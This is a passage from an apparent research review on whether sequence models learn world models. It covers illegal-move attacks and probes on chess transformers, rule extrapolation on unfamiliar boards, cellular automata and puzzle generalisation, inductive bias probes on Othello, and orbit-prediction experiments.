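First, the board-error opponent was weak. It led games to positions where the probe performed badly, but it beat the next-token model trained on 10 million random games only 54.1% of the time, less often than the random opponent did.

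Training the probe together with the network didn't help either. The probe then correctly identified the contents of nearly every square on the large datasets, but the illegal-move opponent's success rate for the same training set barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.6%.

They also compared gradients. The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the last layer's activations gives the direction in which a small change most affects the move prediction. The gradient of the probe's loss gives the corresponding direction for the board prediction. The average cosine distance between the two gradients, which is one minus their cosine and so equals 1 when they are perpendicular, was between 0.966 and 1.000 in each of the 24 models. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the gradients were about as unrelated as random directions.

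The model's illegal moves were usually also illegal on the board as the probe read it. Of the illegal moves that the board-error opponent got the next-token model of human games to make, 19.3% would have been legal on that board. With a jointly trained probe, the figure was 2.3%. In the models trained on 500,000 games, the share was between 26% and 58%, so a misread board could explain more of their errors. But it is hard to say how many without knowing how often an illegal move would be legal on a misread board by chance.

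### Looking for the board in the wrong layer

These results show that a network can make illegal moves even when its last layer contains a correct board. They are much weaker evidence that the network never used a board. After the last layer, only one matrix remains between the activations and the token scores. A network that computed the legal moves from the board in its middle layers would no longer need the board by the last layer, but a probe could still find it there.

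Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took an Othello position with two possible moves. After one move, they edited the model's activations so that a probe decoded the board the other move would have produced. Editing the middle layers changed the model's next prediction to match that board, consistent with other successful edits of Othello boards. Editing the last two layers had no effect, although the probe decoded 99.5% of squares correctly there.

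Karvonen found a similar pattern in chess. He took a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and checked whether the model's moves were legal on a board without it. For the 8-layer model, 41.0% were legal without an edit and 90.4% after edits in several layers. Edits in single layers gave these results:

| Edited layer | Legal moves |
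|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

An edit in the fifth layer shows that the model uses the board, although an experimenter who edited only the last layer would conclude that it doesn't. These models were trained on human games from the same source as Balogh and Jelasity's models, but they process the games character by character, so the result may not apply exactly to theirs.

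The probes' labels could matter too. Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes to identify pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen used "mine" and "yours", the distinction Nanda and colleagues found in Othello-GPT. A probe can be accurate with either kind of label and still miss the directions the network uses.

The jointly trained networks provide the strongest evidence for a disconnect, because they had computed an almost perfect board by the last layer. But the extra objective rewards them only for having the board at the end, so they may finish computing it too late for the layers that choose the move. Other researchers could test this with edits in the middle layers, since all 48 GPT-2 and LLaMA models are available in *chess-models* on Hugging Face.

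The types of illegal move also don't show whether a network has the wrong board or works out the legal moves incorrectly from the right one. Attempts to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check were among the most common. Models trained on random games had particular trouble with king moves, which are legal only if no enemy piece attacks the destination. Tests of chess models that receive the board directly separate the two problems better, since those models don't have to track it.

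### How a rare error becomes a nearly certain one

Even if a model rarely makes illegal moves in ordinary play, an opponent that searches for them can succeed almost every time. Suppose a model replies illegally in 0.15% of positions, about the rate of the next-token model of human games. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 35 replies would be $1 - 0.9985^{35}$, or about 5%. An opponent with 30 legal moves per turn can examine 1,050 positions over those 35 turns. The chance that at least one of them leads to an illegal reply is $1 - 0.9985^{1050}$, or about 79%.

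The random opponent beat the next-token model trained on 10 million random games 67.3% of the time, but the model made an illegal move in only 9.3% of games. At its ordinary error rate of 0.14% per move, about 7% of games of that length would contain an illegal move. The model was therefore about as reliable against random play as its legal-move score implies, and the illegal-move opponent had to search to make illegal moves much more frequent.

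Attack success is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will fail for an ordinary user, but it is more informative about whether the model has learned a general rule. A program that applied the rules of chess correctly would never make an illegal move, whatever its opponent played, but a model can be right 99.86% of the time and still be led into an error in almost every game.

Some models also make illegal moves often against opponents that don't seek them. When the next-token model of human games sampled from its four most probable tokens, the illegal-move opponent succeeded in 65.4% of games, and the self-play opponent, which does not look for errors, succeeded in 62.3%. This sampling method can produce an illegal move even if the model ranks every legal token first, because a player in check may have fewer than four legal options.

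## Positions and rules never seen in training

The chess models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked read lists of moves, so they had to work out the board before they could apply the rules. Mészáros and colleagues gave their model the board directly, and it nearly always chose legal moves, even on kinds of board that they had removed from the training data. Experiments with cellular automata and number puzzles suggest that networks tend to extend rules well when a new case combines familiar parts, and much less well when it depends on a part, or a pairing of parts, about which the training data gave no evidence.

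### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

The model's input is a 77-character text listing the contents of every square, whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available and a few other details. The model has 270 million parameters in 16 layers and learned to predict the move that Stockfish rated best. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and it can choose an illegal one. On a typical board with 30 legal moves, a random choice would be legal 1.5% of the time.

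The removed boards are ones that only pawn promotion can produce. Either a player has more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues tested the model on about 1,000 boards of each kind below. The last two columns show how often its move was Stockfish's first choice or among Stockfish's top ten:

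| Boards | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar boards from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Games with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
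| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The input format makes the high legality scores less surprising. Each square has its own place in the text, and the training data contained queens all over the board. A queen on d5 moves the same way whether the player has one queen or three, so the model can combine what it learned about individual pieces.

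Errors are more likely when a move's legality depends on several pieces at once. On the puzzles with removed combinations, all four of the model's illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack). The model usually avoided this error, since 342 of the boards contained a pinned piece.

Pins can't explain the errors on the crowded boards. White has up to 15 knights and four rooks there, but Black has only a king, which cannot pin anything. About one move in ten must therefore have broken a simpler rule, for example by landing on a square that White already occupied. A model can apparently fail even with familiar pieces on familiar squares if there are far more of them than usual. Interference between overlapping features would produce this pattern, but Mészáros and colleagues did not examine the activations.

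### Following the rules and playing well

Mészáros and colleagues distinguish rule extrapolation (choosing legal moves in unfamiliar situations) from strategy adaptation (choosing good moves in those situations). In the table, agreement with Stockfish falls much more than legality does, but agreement measures move quality better on some boards than on others.

Comparing the model's moves with Stockfish's works best for puzzles, which usually have only one good move, and there the model lost little accuracy. The share of puzzles it solved completely also fell only from 58.8% to 54.7%. On the other boards, a move can differ from Stockfish's and still be good. For example, a player with three queens is usually winning, and many moves may lead to checkmate. The later study reused labelled boards that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) created for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.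 When several moves tied for best, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily.

The top-ten scores for starting positions are also misleading. At most 20 moves are legal there, and players choose from only about 12 if they rarely advance a pawn by a single square. A random choice among those 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time, close to the model's scores of 84.6% and 88.8%.

The model's openings are better evidence that it adapted weakly. On the 959 shuffled boards of Chess960, the model advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 695 times, while Stockfish did so 267 times. Stockfish varied its opening based on the arrangement of the pieces much more than the model did.

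In full games, the model played 500 games of each variant against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine for Horde:

| Variant | Legal moves | Place among six players | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 61% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 36% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 15% |

Stockfish played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game for both sides, so the model's weaker results can't come only from bad openings. Its legality score also excludes these early positions, which are the most unusual.

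In Horde, the model won 31 of 250 games as White, who starts with 36 pawns, and 45 of 250 as Black, who has a normal army and must capture all of White's pieces. It may have done better as Black without adapting to the new goal, because the input doesn't describe that goal and capturing undefended pieces is usually good in standard chess too.

The model's Lichess ratings, 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess, seem to contradict the Chess960 result. But it played humans in 57% of its Chess960 games and only 14% of its standard games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 also weakens human players, who rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for good moves as usual.

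Ruoss and colleagues had found a large drop in playing strength in Chess960 a year earlier. Against other programs, their 9-million-parameter transformer was rated 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. A separate program supplied only legal moves for the transformer to evaluate, so illegal moves did not contribute to the drop.

A chess network can play well without learning to separate legal moves from illegal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues let a network trained to predict move values choose from all 1,968 moves, the move it rated highest was legal on only 0.5% of ordinary test boards, because its training had never included values for illegal moves. A network trained to predict the best move directly chose a legal one on 99.5% of the same boards. The retitled version of the 2025 study, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes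 rule-following as robust and strategy as more limited.

### How much seeing the board explains

The available results don't show a clear difference in reliability between models given the board position as input and models trained on move lists. There is good reason to expect fewer errors from models given the position, because they don't have to work it out from the moves.

In ordinary games, the two models make legal moves at similar rates, 99.92% for the model that reads the board and 99.85% for Balogh and Jelasity's model of human games. On unfamiliar boards, Mészáros and colleagues measure failures per move, while Balogh and Jelasity count games with at least one failure. If a model makes an illegal move 3% of the time, about the rate on most of the unfamiliar boards, it will do so at least once in roughly two thirds of 35-move games. That is no better than the move-list model did against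 a random opponent after a chaotic opening. Mészáros and colleagues also did not use an opponent that searches for errors.

The model that takes the board as input also has three times as many parameters, and it was trained on individual positions, with duplicates removed, rather than whole games. To isolate the effect of the input, researchers would have to train equally large networks on the same positions, giving some the board and others the moves.

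A board description also leaves out earlier positions, which are part of the game's state because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The model therefore can't predict such a draw, and it drew 41% of its fastest standard games on Lichess.

### One entry missing from a rule

A new chess position still follows rules that the training data illustrated many times. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) went further and removed part of a rule from the training targets. The rules were for cellular automata, which are rows of cells with the value 0 or 1 that all change at once according to the cells around them. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

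Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by never scoring the network's prediction where that pattern occurred. If the hidden pattern is 110, the others compare with it as follows:

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 (hidden) |
| One | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| Three | 001 | 1 |

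Interpolation here means predicting an unseen case from its similarity to seen ones. Suppose each visible pattern adds weight $w(d)$ to its own next value, where $d$ is the number of cells that differ from the hidden pattern, and more distant patterns never get more weight than closer ones. The correct answer, 0, receives $3w(2)$, and the wrong answer receives $3w(1) + w(3)$. The correct answer can therefore tie at best, and it loses with any normal weighting. Changing one cell always flips the result under Rule 150, so the same is true of every hidden pattern. Gray proves that several standard methods, including random forests and Gaussian processes, must also give the wrong answer.

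This proof covers only similarity between the patterns as given. A method that assumed in advance that the rule depends on whether counts are odd or even could fill the gap from the visible entries alone.

The network also had indirect evidence of the missing entry, because it predicted four steps in a row and used its own predictions as input for the next step. If it gave a cell the wrong value in the first step, all three groups containing that cell were wrong in the second, and training penalised the resulting errors wherever the true pattern was a visible one. The training targets never included the missing entry, but they contained enough information to work it out. A solver that Gray wrote could always determine the hidden values from two steps, but never from one. Othello-GPT learned the colours of discs from similarly indirect evidence, since no token gives a disc's colour.

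### Why some runs fail

Gray counts a network as successful if it reaches at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 networks succeeded, and all eight had one of the same two patterns hidden. Of 60 networks trained for 220 passes with one of the other six patterns hidden, 47 succeeded. Two of the successful networks had perfect accuracy, and Gray confirmed that they computed the odd-or-even rule.

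Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85%, probably because the network's many other errors obscured the indirect signal.

Some networks instead settle on an alternative rule that fits the visible targets. This seems to happen mainly when the hidden pattern is 000 or 111. Only 7 of 20 long runs succeeded with these two patterns, compared with all 40 with the other four. An alternative is possible despite the solver's unique answer because the solver works with zeros and ones, while the network passes probabilities from one step to the next. The network might learn to correct a wrong intermediate value later, though Gray did not test this.

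The number of visible patterns matters too. For one rule with five-cell groups and 32 patterns, all ten networks succeeded when 14 patterns were hidden, but none did when 16 were. For another five-cell rule, all ten succeeded even with 24 hidden, so the limit depends on the rule.

With eight patterns hidden, none of the ten networks trained on single steps succeeded. Only one succeeded when Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 between steps. A transformer can therefore learn an entry that never appears in its targets, but the training method here differed from ordinary next-token prediction, which always supplies the true earlier tokens.

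### New rules shown in the input

A network can also follow a rule that is absent from its training data if the input shows the rule being applied. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) found that transformers could learn a whole class of automaton rules but did worse when predicting several steps ahead. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that two-layer transformers could continue unfamiliar automata almost perfectly when the rules were deterministic.

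Their evidence suggests that the networks look up precedents. The first layer collects the cells that determine the next value, and the second finds earlier places in the input where those cells had the same values, then uses what followed. If a pattern $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times and value $y$ followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, the best possible prediction is

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{n_{c,y} + \alpha}{n_c + V\alpha},$$

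where $V$ is the number of possible values and $\alpha$ depends on how random the training rules were. If the pattern has not occurred yet, both counts are zero, and the formula gives every value the same probability, $1/V$. In this experiment, Kazemian and colleagues drew the entries of each rule independently, so the other entries say nothing about a missing one.

A network can sometimes infer an outcome missing from its input from a related one. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) used rules in which certain pairs of patterns always had opposite outcomes, and withheld one of the pair from the input. Standard transformers of four sizes got between 0.2% and 78.6% of whole continuations right. They got 25.8% to 85.6% right when the input showed every pattern they needed, and small architectural changes raised accuracy to 99.9%.

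### Number puzzles with four levels of novelty

In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) varied how new each test case was. They used Sudoku-like puzzles in which every row and column of a 6-by-6 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each puzzle also obeys two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. For example, a rule might require each number in the last column to be 3 higher than the first number in its row, wrapping from 6 back to 1.

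The network receives these extra rules as symbols, as two solved grids that obey them, or not at all, and has to fill in the blanks. It has about 1.1 million parameters and no attention, so its results may not carry over to transformers. These are the shares of puzzles it solved completely, with the newest kind of case, an unseen rule, split in two:

| What is new | Rules as symbols | Two solved grids | No information |
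|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 99.2% | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| The combination of rules | 98.5% | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| A pairing of rules | 67.6% | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| A rule whose parts training had paired | 79.0% | 90.8% | 56.7% |
| A rule with parts training never paired | 34.6% | 65.0% | 52.1% |

The symbols for each rule specify its type, whether it concerns rows or columns, which ones, and a number. For the bottom row, Gangloff and Hůla tested the network on rules that link two columns. Its training had included links between rows and other rules about columns, but no links between columns. The network did worse with a correct description than with no description.

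Adding other column links to the training data raised the score for symbols from 34.6% to 79.0% on the same test puzzles, so the missing pairing was the main obstacle. For pairings of whole rules, a few examples can be enough to improve the score. When 25 of the 500 rule sets used in training combined the two groups that training had otherwise kept apart, the score for symbols rose from 67.6% to 89.2%. With 100 such rule sets, it reached 96.6%.

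Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network trained with a correct description of every puzzle never learns to infer the rules from the numbers in the grid, so it cannot use the grid to correct its misreading of an unfamiliar description. When they blanked out the description for half of the training examples, the score in the bottom row rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, above that of the network without information. This supports their explanation, although they did not examine the network's internal representations.

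### Familiar parts that affect one another

The chess results show that a network doesn't always need to see parts together in training to handle them together later. Mészáros and colleagues removed every board with two or more white queens from the training data, yet the model made legal moves on 97.2% of boards with too many pieces of one type. A second white queen restricts the first only as any other white piece would, so the model has almost nothing new to learn about the pair. In the number puzzles, by contrast, the network has to learn what "link" means when it applies to columns.

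Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, tested transformers on problems where familiar actions interact more than in training. The models are given two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must write a sequence of actions that turns one into the other, for example by shifting a row or rotating a small block. After training on 30 million examples, the largest model solved 79.6% of new problems made the same way. It solved only 55.3% of problems that often included combinations of actions whose effects mostly cancel out, and 15.8% of the hardest third.

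Some sequences in the hardest third were longer than any in training, but length doesn't explain the whole drop. The model solved only 54.3% of the middle third, where all the sequences had lengths seen in training. When Qi and colleagues changed the problems so that the actions interacted less, the model's score rose to about what it was on the ordinary test. The same happened when they supplied every action except the last, so the difficulty also lies in working out a sequence from its result.

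Gray found a similar weakness with arithmetic. In each problem, a transformer must identify two unknown operations from the result of applying them in turn, then apply them to another number. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs, and each training run left out one pair. The transformers solved 88% to 94% of problems with familiar pairs but an average of 41.8% with the missing pair, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. A simple program that learned each operation separately from the same training examples, then tried every pair, scored at least 99.2% on all seven missing pairs for which Gray lists its results. The examples therefore contained enough information about each operation, but the transformers could only partly use it in a new pair.

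## Whether a model carries the state over to new tasks

The tests so far have mostly used the task a model was trained on, predicting what comes next. A model that represents the state should also be useful for tasks it was not trained on. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave trained models a few examples of a new task and examined how they generalised. The transformers did poorly on the five-position line, in Othello and on simulated planetary orbits. Later studies attribute part of the orbit failure to the test method and part to how the data presented the planets' positions.

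### Labels that depend only on the state

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on new data. Many different functions fit a hundred examples equally well, so what the network predicts elsewhere depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when it must extrapolate from few examples. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned the state should favour functions of the state. They test this with an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it changes the network's own weights:

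1. Toss a coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Use the fine-tuned copy to label 2,000 other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, for 100 fine-tuned copies in all.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that a copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives to sequence $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. Two rates of agreement matter, one for pairs of sequences in the same state and one for pairs in different states:

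$$A_{\text{same}} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad A_{\text{diff}} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

A learner that works from the state has $A_{\text{same}} = 1$. Its $A_{\text{diff}}$ is 1/2, because two coins match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which corresponds to

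$$\text{R-IB} = 2A_{\text{same}} - 1, \qquad \text{D-IB} = 2\,(1 - A_{\text{diff}}).$$

R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the bias towards distinguishing it. Here are invented labels for three walks on the line, after fine-tuning on four datasets:

| Sequence | Position | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, left, right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
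| stay, stay, right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two walks end at the same position. They get the same label in three of the four datasets, so $A_{\text{same}}$ is 0.75 and R-IB is 0.5. The third walk ends elsewhere. Its label matches the first walk's in two datasets and the second walk's in three, so $A_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.625 and D-IB is 0.75.

Neither score means much alone. A learner that gives every sequence the same label has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that labels each sequence by a coin toss has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1. In both cases the two rates of agreement are equal, so the difference between those rates is a better guide to whether the state affects the labels.

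### Results on the line

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on random walks, and the top prediction of every one was always legal. They also fine-tuned untrained networks for comparison. The last two columns convert the published scores into rates of agreement:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Agreement, same position | Agreement, different positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.268 | 0.742 | 63% | 63% |
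| Pretrained transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 74% | 66% |
| Untrained LSTM | 0.456 | 0.718 | 73% | 64% |
| Pretrained LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 89% | 54% |
| Perfect learner | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Pretraining made the transformer only slightly more likely to make matching predictions for two walks with the same endpoint than for two walks with different endpoints. The LSTM came much closer to the ideal. Mamba, Mamba-2 and a simple recurrent network (RNN) fell between the two. Scores were high on lines with two positions and declined as Vafa and colleagues added more. The transformer consistently did worst.

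The transformer may have tracked the position despite its low scores. A network could store the position as a single quantity that grows from 1 to 5. Labels such as 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 would then be hard to learn, because neighbouring positions would have similar representations but often different labels. The coin tosses assign labels without regard to the order of the positions, so the probe's results depend on how a network arranges the states as well as whether it contains them.

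### Othello boards and an untrained competitor

In Othello, the pretrained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board state from such networks. Yet the pretrained transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe than an untrained one. Its R-IB was 0.703, compared with 0.708 for the untrained transformer, and its D-IB was 0.624, compared with 0.843.

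The untrained transformer's scores are surprisingly good, and the choice of test games may explain them. Random Othello games seldom reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. To prevent a network from succeeding just by recognising reordered moves, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another. But they also tested every shorter beginning of these openings, and two beginnings often contain different moves, so they occupy different squares and must produce different boards. A model could therefore separate many of the boards using only which squares had been played. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly over the sequence, which makes it sensitive to which moves occurred and less sensitive to their order. If this is the reason for its scores, the comparison is weak evidence about whether a model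 tracks who owns each disc, which is the part of the board that is hard to compute.

The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. The gap between the two rates of agreement grew from about 11 to 22 percentage points, still well short of the ideal 50.

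Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on three natural questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and which colour has more along the edges. These results look very different:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | More discs | Top or bottom | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
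| Pretrained transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Untrained RNN | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Pretrained RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% | 85.6% | 96.4% |
| Pretrained Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

Pretraining reduced the transformer's error rate on the first question from 24.6% to 4.4%, so the model had clearly learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks. The inductive bias probe, however, suggests it gained nothing from pretraining.

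Vafa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy on the three questions as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, without their signs. Correlations calculated from their published scores for all ten networks have the same sizes but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. Much of the effect comes from the untrained RNN, whose labels were close to random. This gives it a high D-IB and a ratio of about 23, while every other network is below 5. Without it, the correlation on the edge question weakens from −0.96 to about −0.4. The Othello results therefore do not support the claim that this probe predicts success on useful new tasks.

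Other evidence does link an accurate state to later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some with the extra task of predicting the cube's state. When the amount of fine-tuning was the same, a probe's accuracy in reading the state strongly predicted the network's gain from later reinforcement learning.

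### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may generalise by something simpler. Vafa and colleagues suggest that they group states that have the same legal next tokens, since next-token prediction doesn't reward finer distinctions in the short run. On the line, such a network would treat positions 2, 3 and 4 as the same state.

In a first check, networks pretrained on one million Othello games were fine-tuned to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, yet the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true board exactly. This fits the suggestion that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. But many discs don't affect which moves are legal, so even random errors would sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged. A comparison with boards containing the same number of random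 errors would show how much of the match is due to grouping.

The second check splits D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens and one for pairs with different ones. Suppose a learner merges positions 2, 3 and 4 completely. Of the ten pairs of different positions, three lie within the merged group and always get the same label, and the other seven agree half the time. If all ten pairs are equally common, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is

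$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 7 \times \tfrac12}{10} = 0.65,$$

and D-IB is 0.7. The split scores are 0 for the three pairs inside the group and 1 for the seven others. The pretrained networks showed a gap in the same direction, but a much smaller one:

| Network | Line, same legal tokens | Line, different legal tokens | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
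| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Complete grouping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Vafa and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant for all five architectures. The networks tend to treat states with the same legal moves alike, but they still distinguish them much of the time. The gap could also arise because these states are similar in other ways. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which share the same legal tokens, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal tokens are 2.3 steps apart, so a network that gave nearby positions similar labels would show the same pattern. Othello boards with identical legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways. The random-walk taxi model, at least, groups intersections by their legal turns and still encodes each intersection accurately.

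### Ten million solar systems

The best-known result in the 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues concerns whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits also learns Newton's law. Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will go. Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

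The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The simulation ignores the pull between planets, because it is weak, and computes each orbit around the star separately. Each sequence lists the positions of the bodies at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The sequences total 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions.

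The model predicted positions in systems it had not seen with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeated the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It is continuous, so Vafa and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with random linear functions of the state. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each of 100 such functions and compared the results with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. If the network generalised by state, it should give similar outputs for two moments in two orbits whenever the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

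They then asked for the force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

In the first force test, they fine-tuned the network on our own solar system with the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they used 10,000 systems and asked only for the strength of the force. They searched for a formula that reproduces the network's answers from $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$, a method called symbolic regression. They did this five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 points, which they call a galaxy. The search returned a different formula each time. In the second galaxy it was

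$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big).$$

Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a simple nearest-neighbour method, ran the same search on its predictions, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

They conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample, but the formulas don't support such a specific reading. All five describe the same fine-tuned network on random samples of the same test systems, so they are five descriptions of one function. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so in units of solar masses the inner cosine in the second formula is almost exactly 1, and the formula gives about 0.54 for every planet. When no short formula fits, one would expect the search to be unstable and sometimes settle on a constant. The safe conclusion is that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law.

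The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass $m_1$ directly, and the sequences contain almost no information about it. A planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so a heavy and a light planet can follow the same orbit while the forces on them differ a thousandfold. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network still had to identify the system and recall the scale of its forces. In the solar-system test, they removed the problem by rescaling the forces in each orbit.

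For a fairer comparison, Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move visibly around their common centre. The relative sizes of the two orbits reveal the ratio of the masses, and the orbital speed reveals their sum. The probe results were still poor, and the search returned $F \propto m_1 / e^r$, so missing information about the masses does not fully explain the failure.

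### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the network's internal representation. A bad result could therefore mean that the network never represented the force, or that it did and fine-tuning overwrote it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force. These are averages over 50 test sets of unfamiliar systems:

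| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The unchanged network thus contained much of the information that the fine-tuned one failed to use. The activations changed most in the later layers, where neurons became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance but no less correlated with the masses. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula in the linear readout's predictions and found a $1/r^2$ term, but also a term that Newton's law doesn't contain.

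They blame the narrow fine-tuning data. In their reconstruction, every star had the mass of the sun, whereas the original training had covered a wide range of masses. This explanation fits the test on our solar system but is less convincing for the larger force test, because Vafa and colleagues describe sampling its stars from the full range of masses.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network knew beforehand. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae poorly. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the true values, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuned network had presumably learned the quantity from the new examples, so its success was not evidence of what it knew before.

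The readable force is also limited evidence, because its average error of 24.5% is large for a law that fixes the force exactly, and the researchers did not edit the activations to see whether the orbit predictions depend on it. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) used a simulated cart and pole to show that the state can stay perfectly readable even when a model has learned the wrong dynamics.

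The two groups also measure different things, since Internò and colleagues test what the network already represents and Vafa and colleagues test what it learns from further training. A network that represents the force but loses that representation during fine-tuning is still a poor starting point for fine-tuning on problems about forces. The 2026 result changes the explanation of the failure and suggests a remedy, which is to freeze the network and train only a small readout.

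### Seven thousand unrelated numbers

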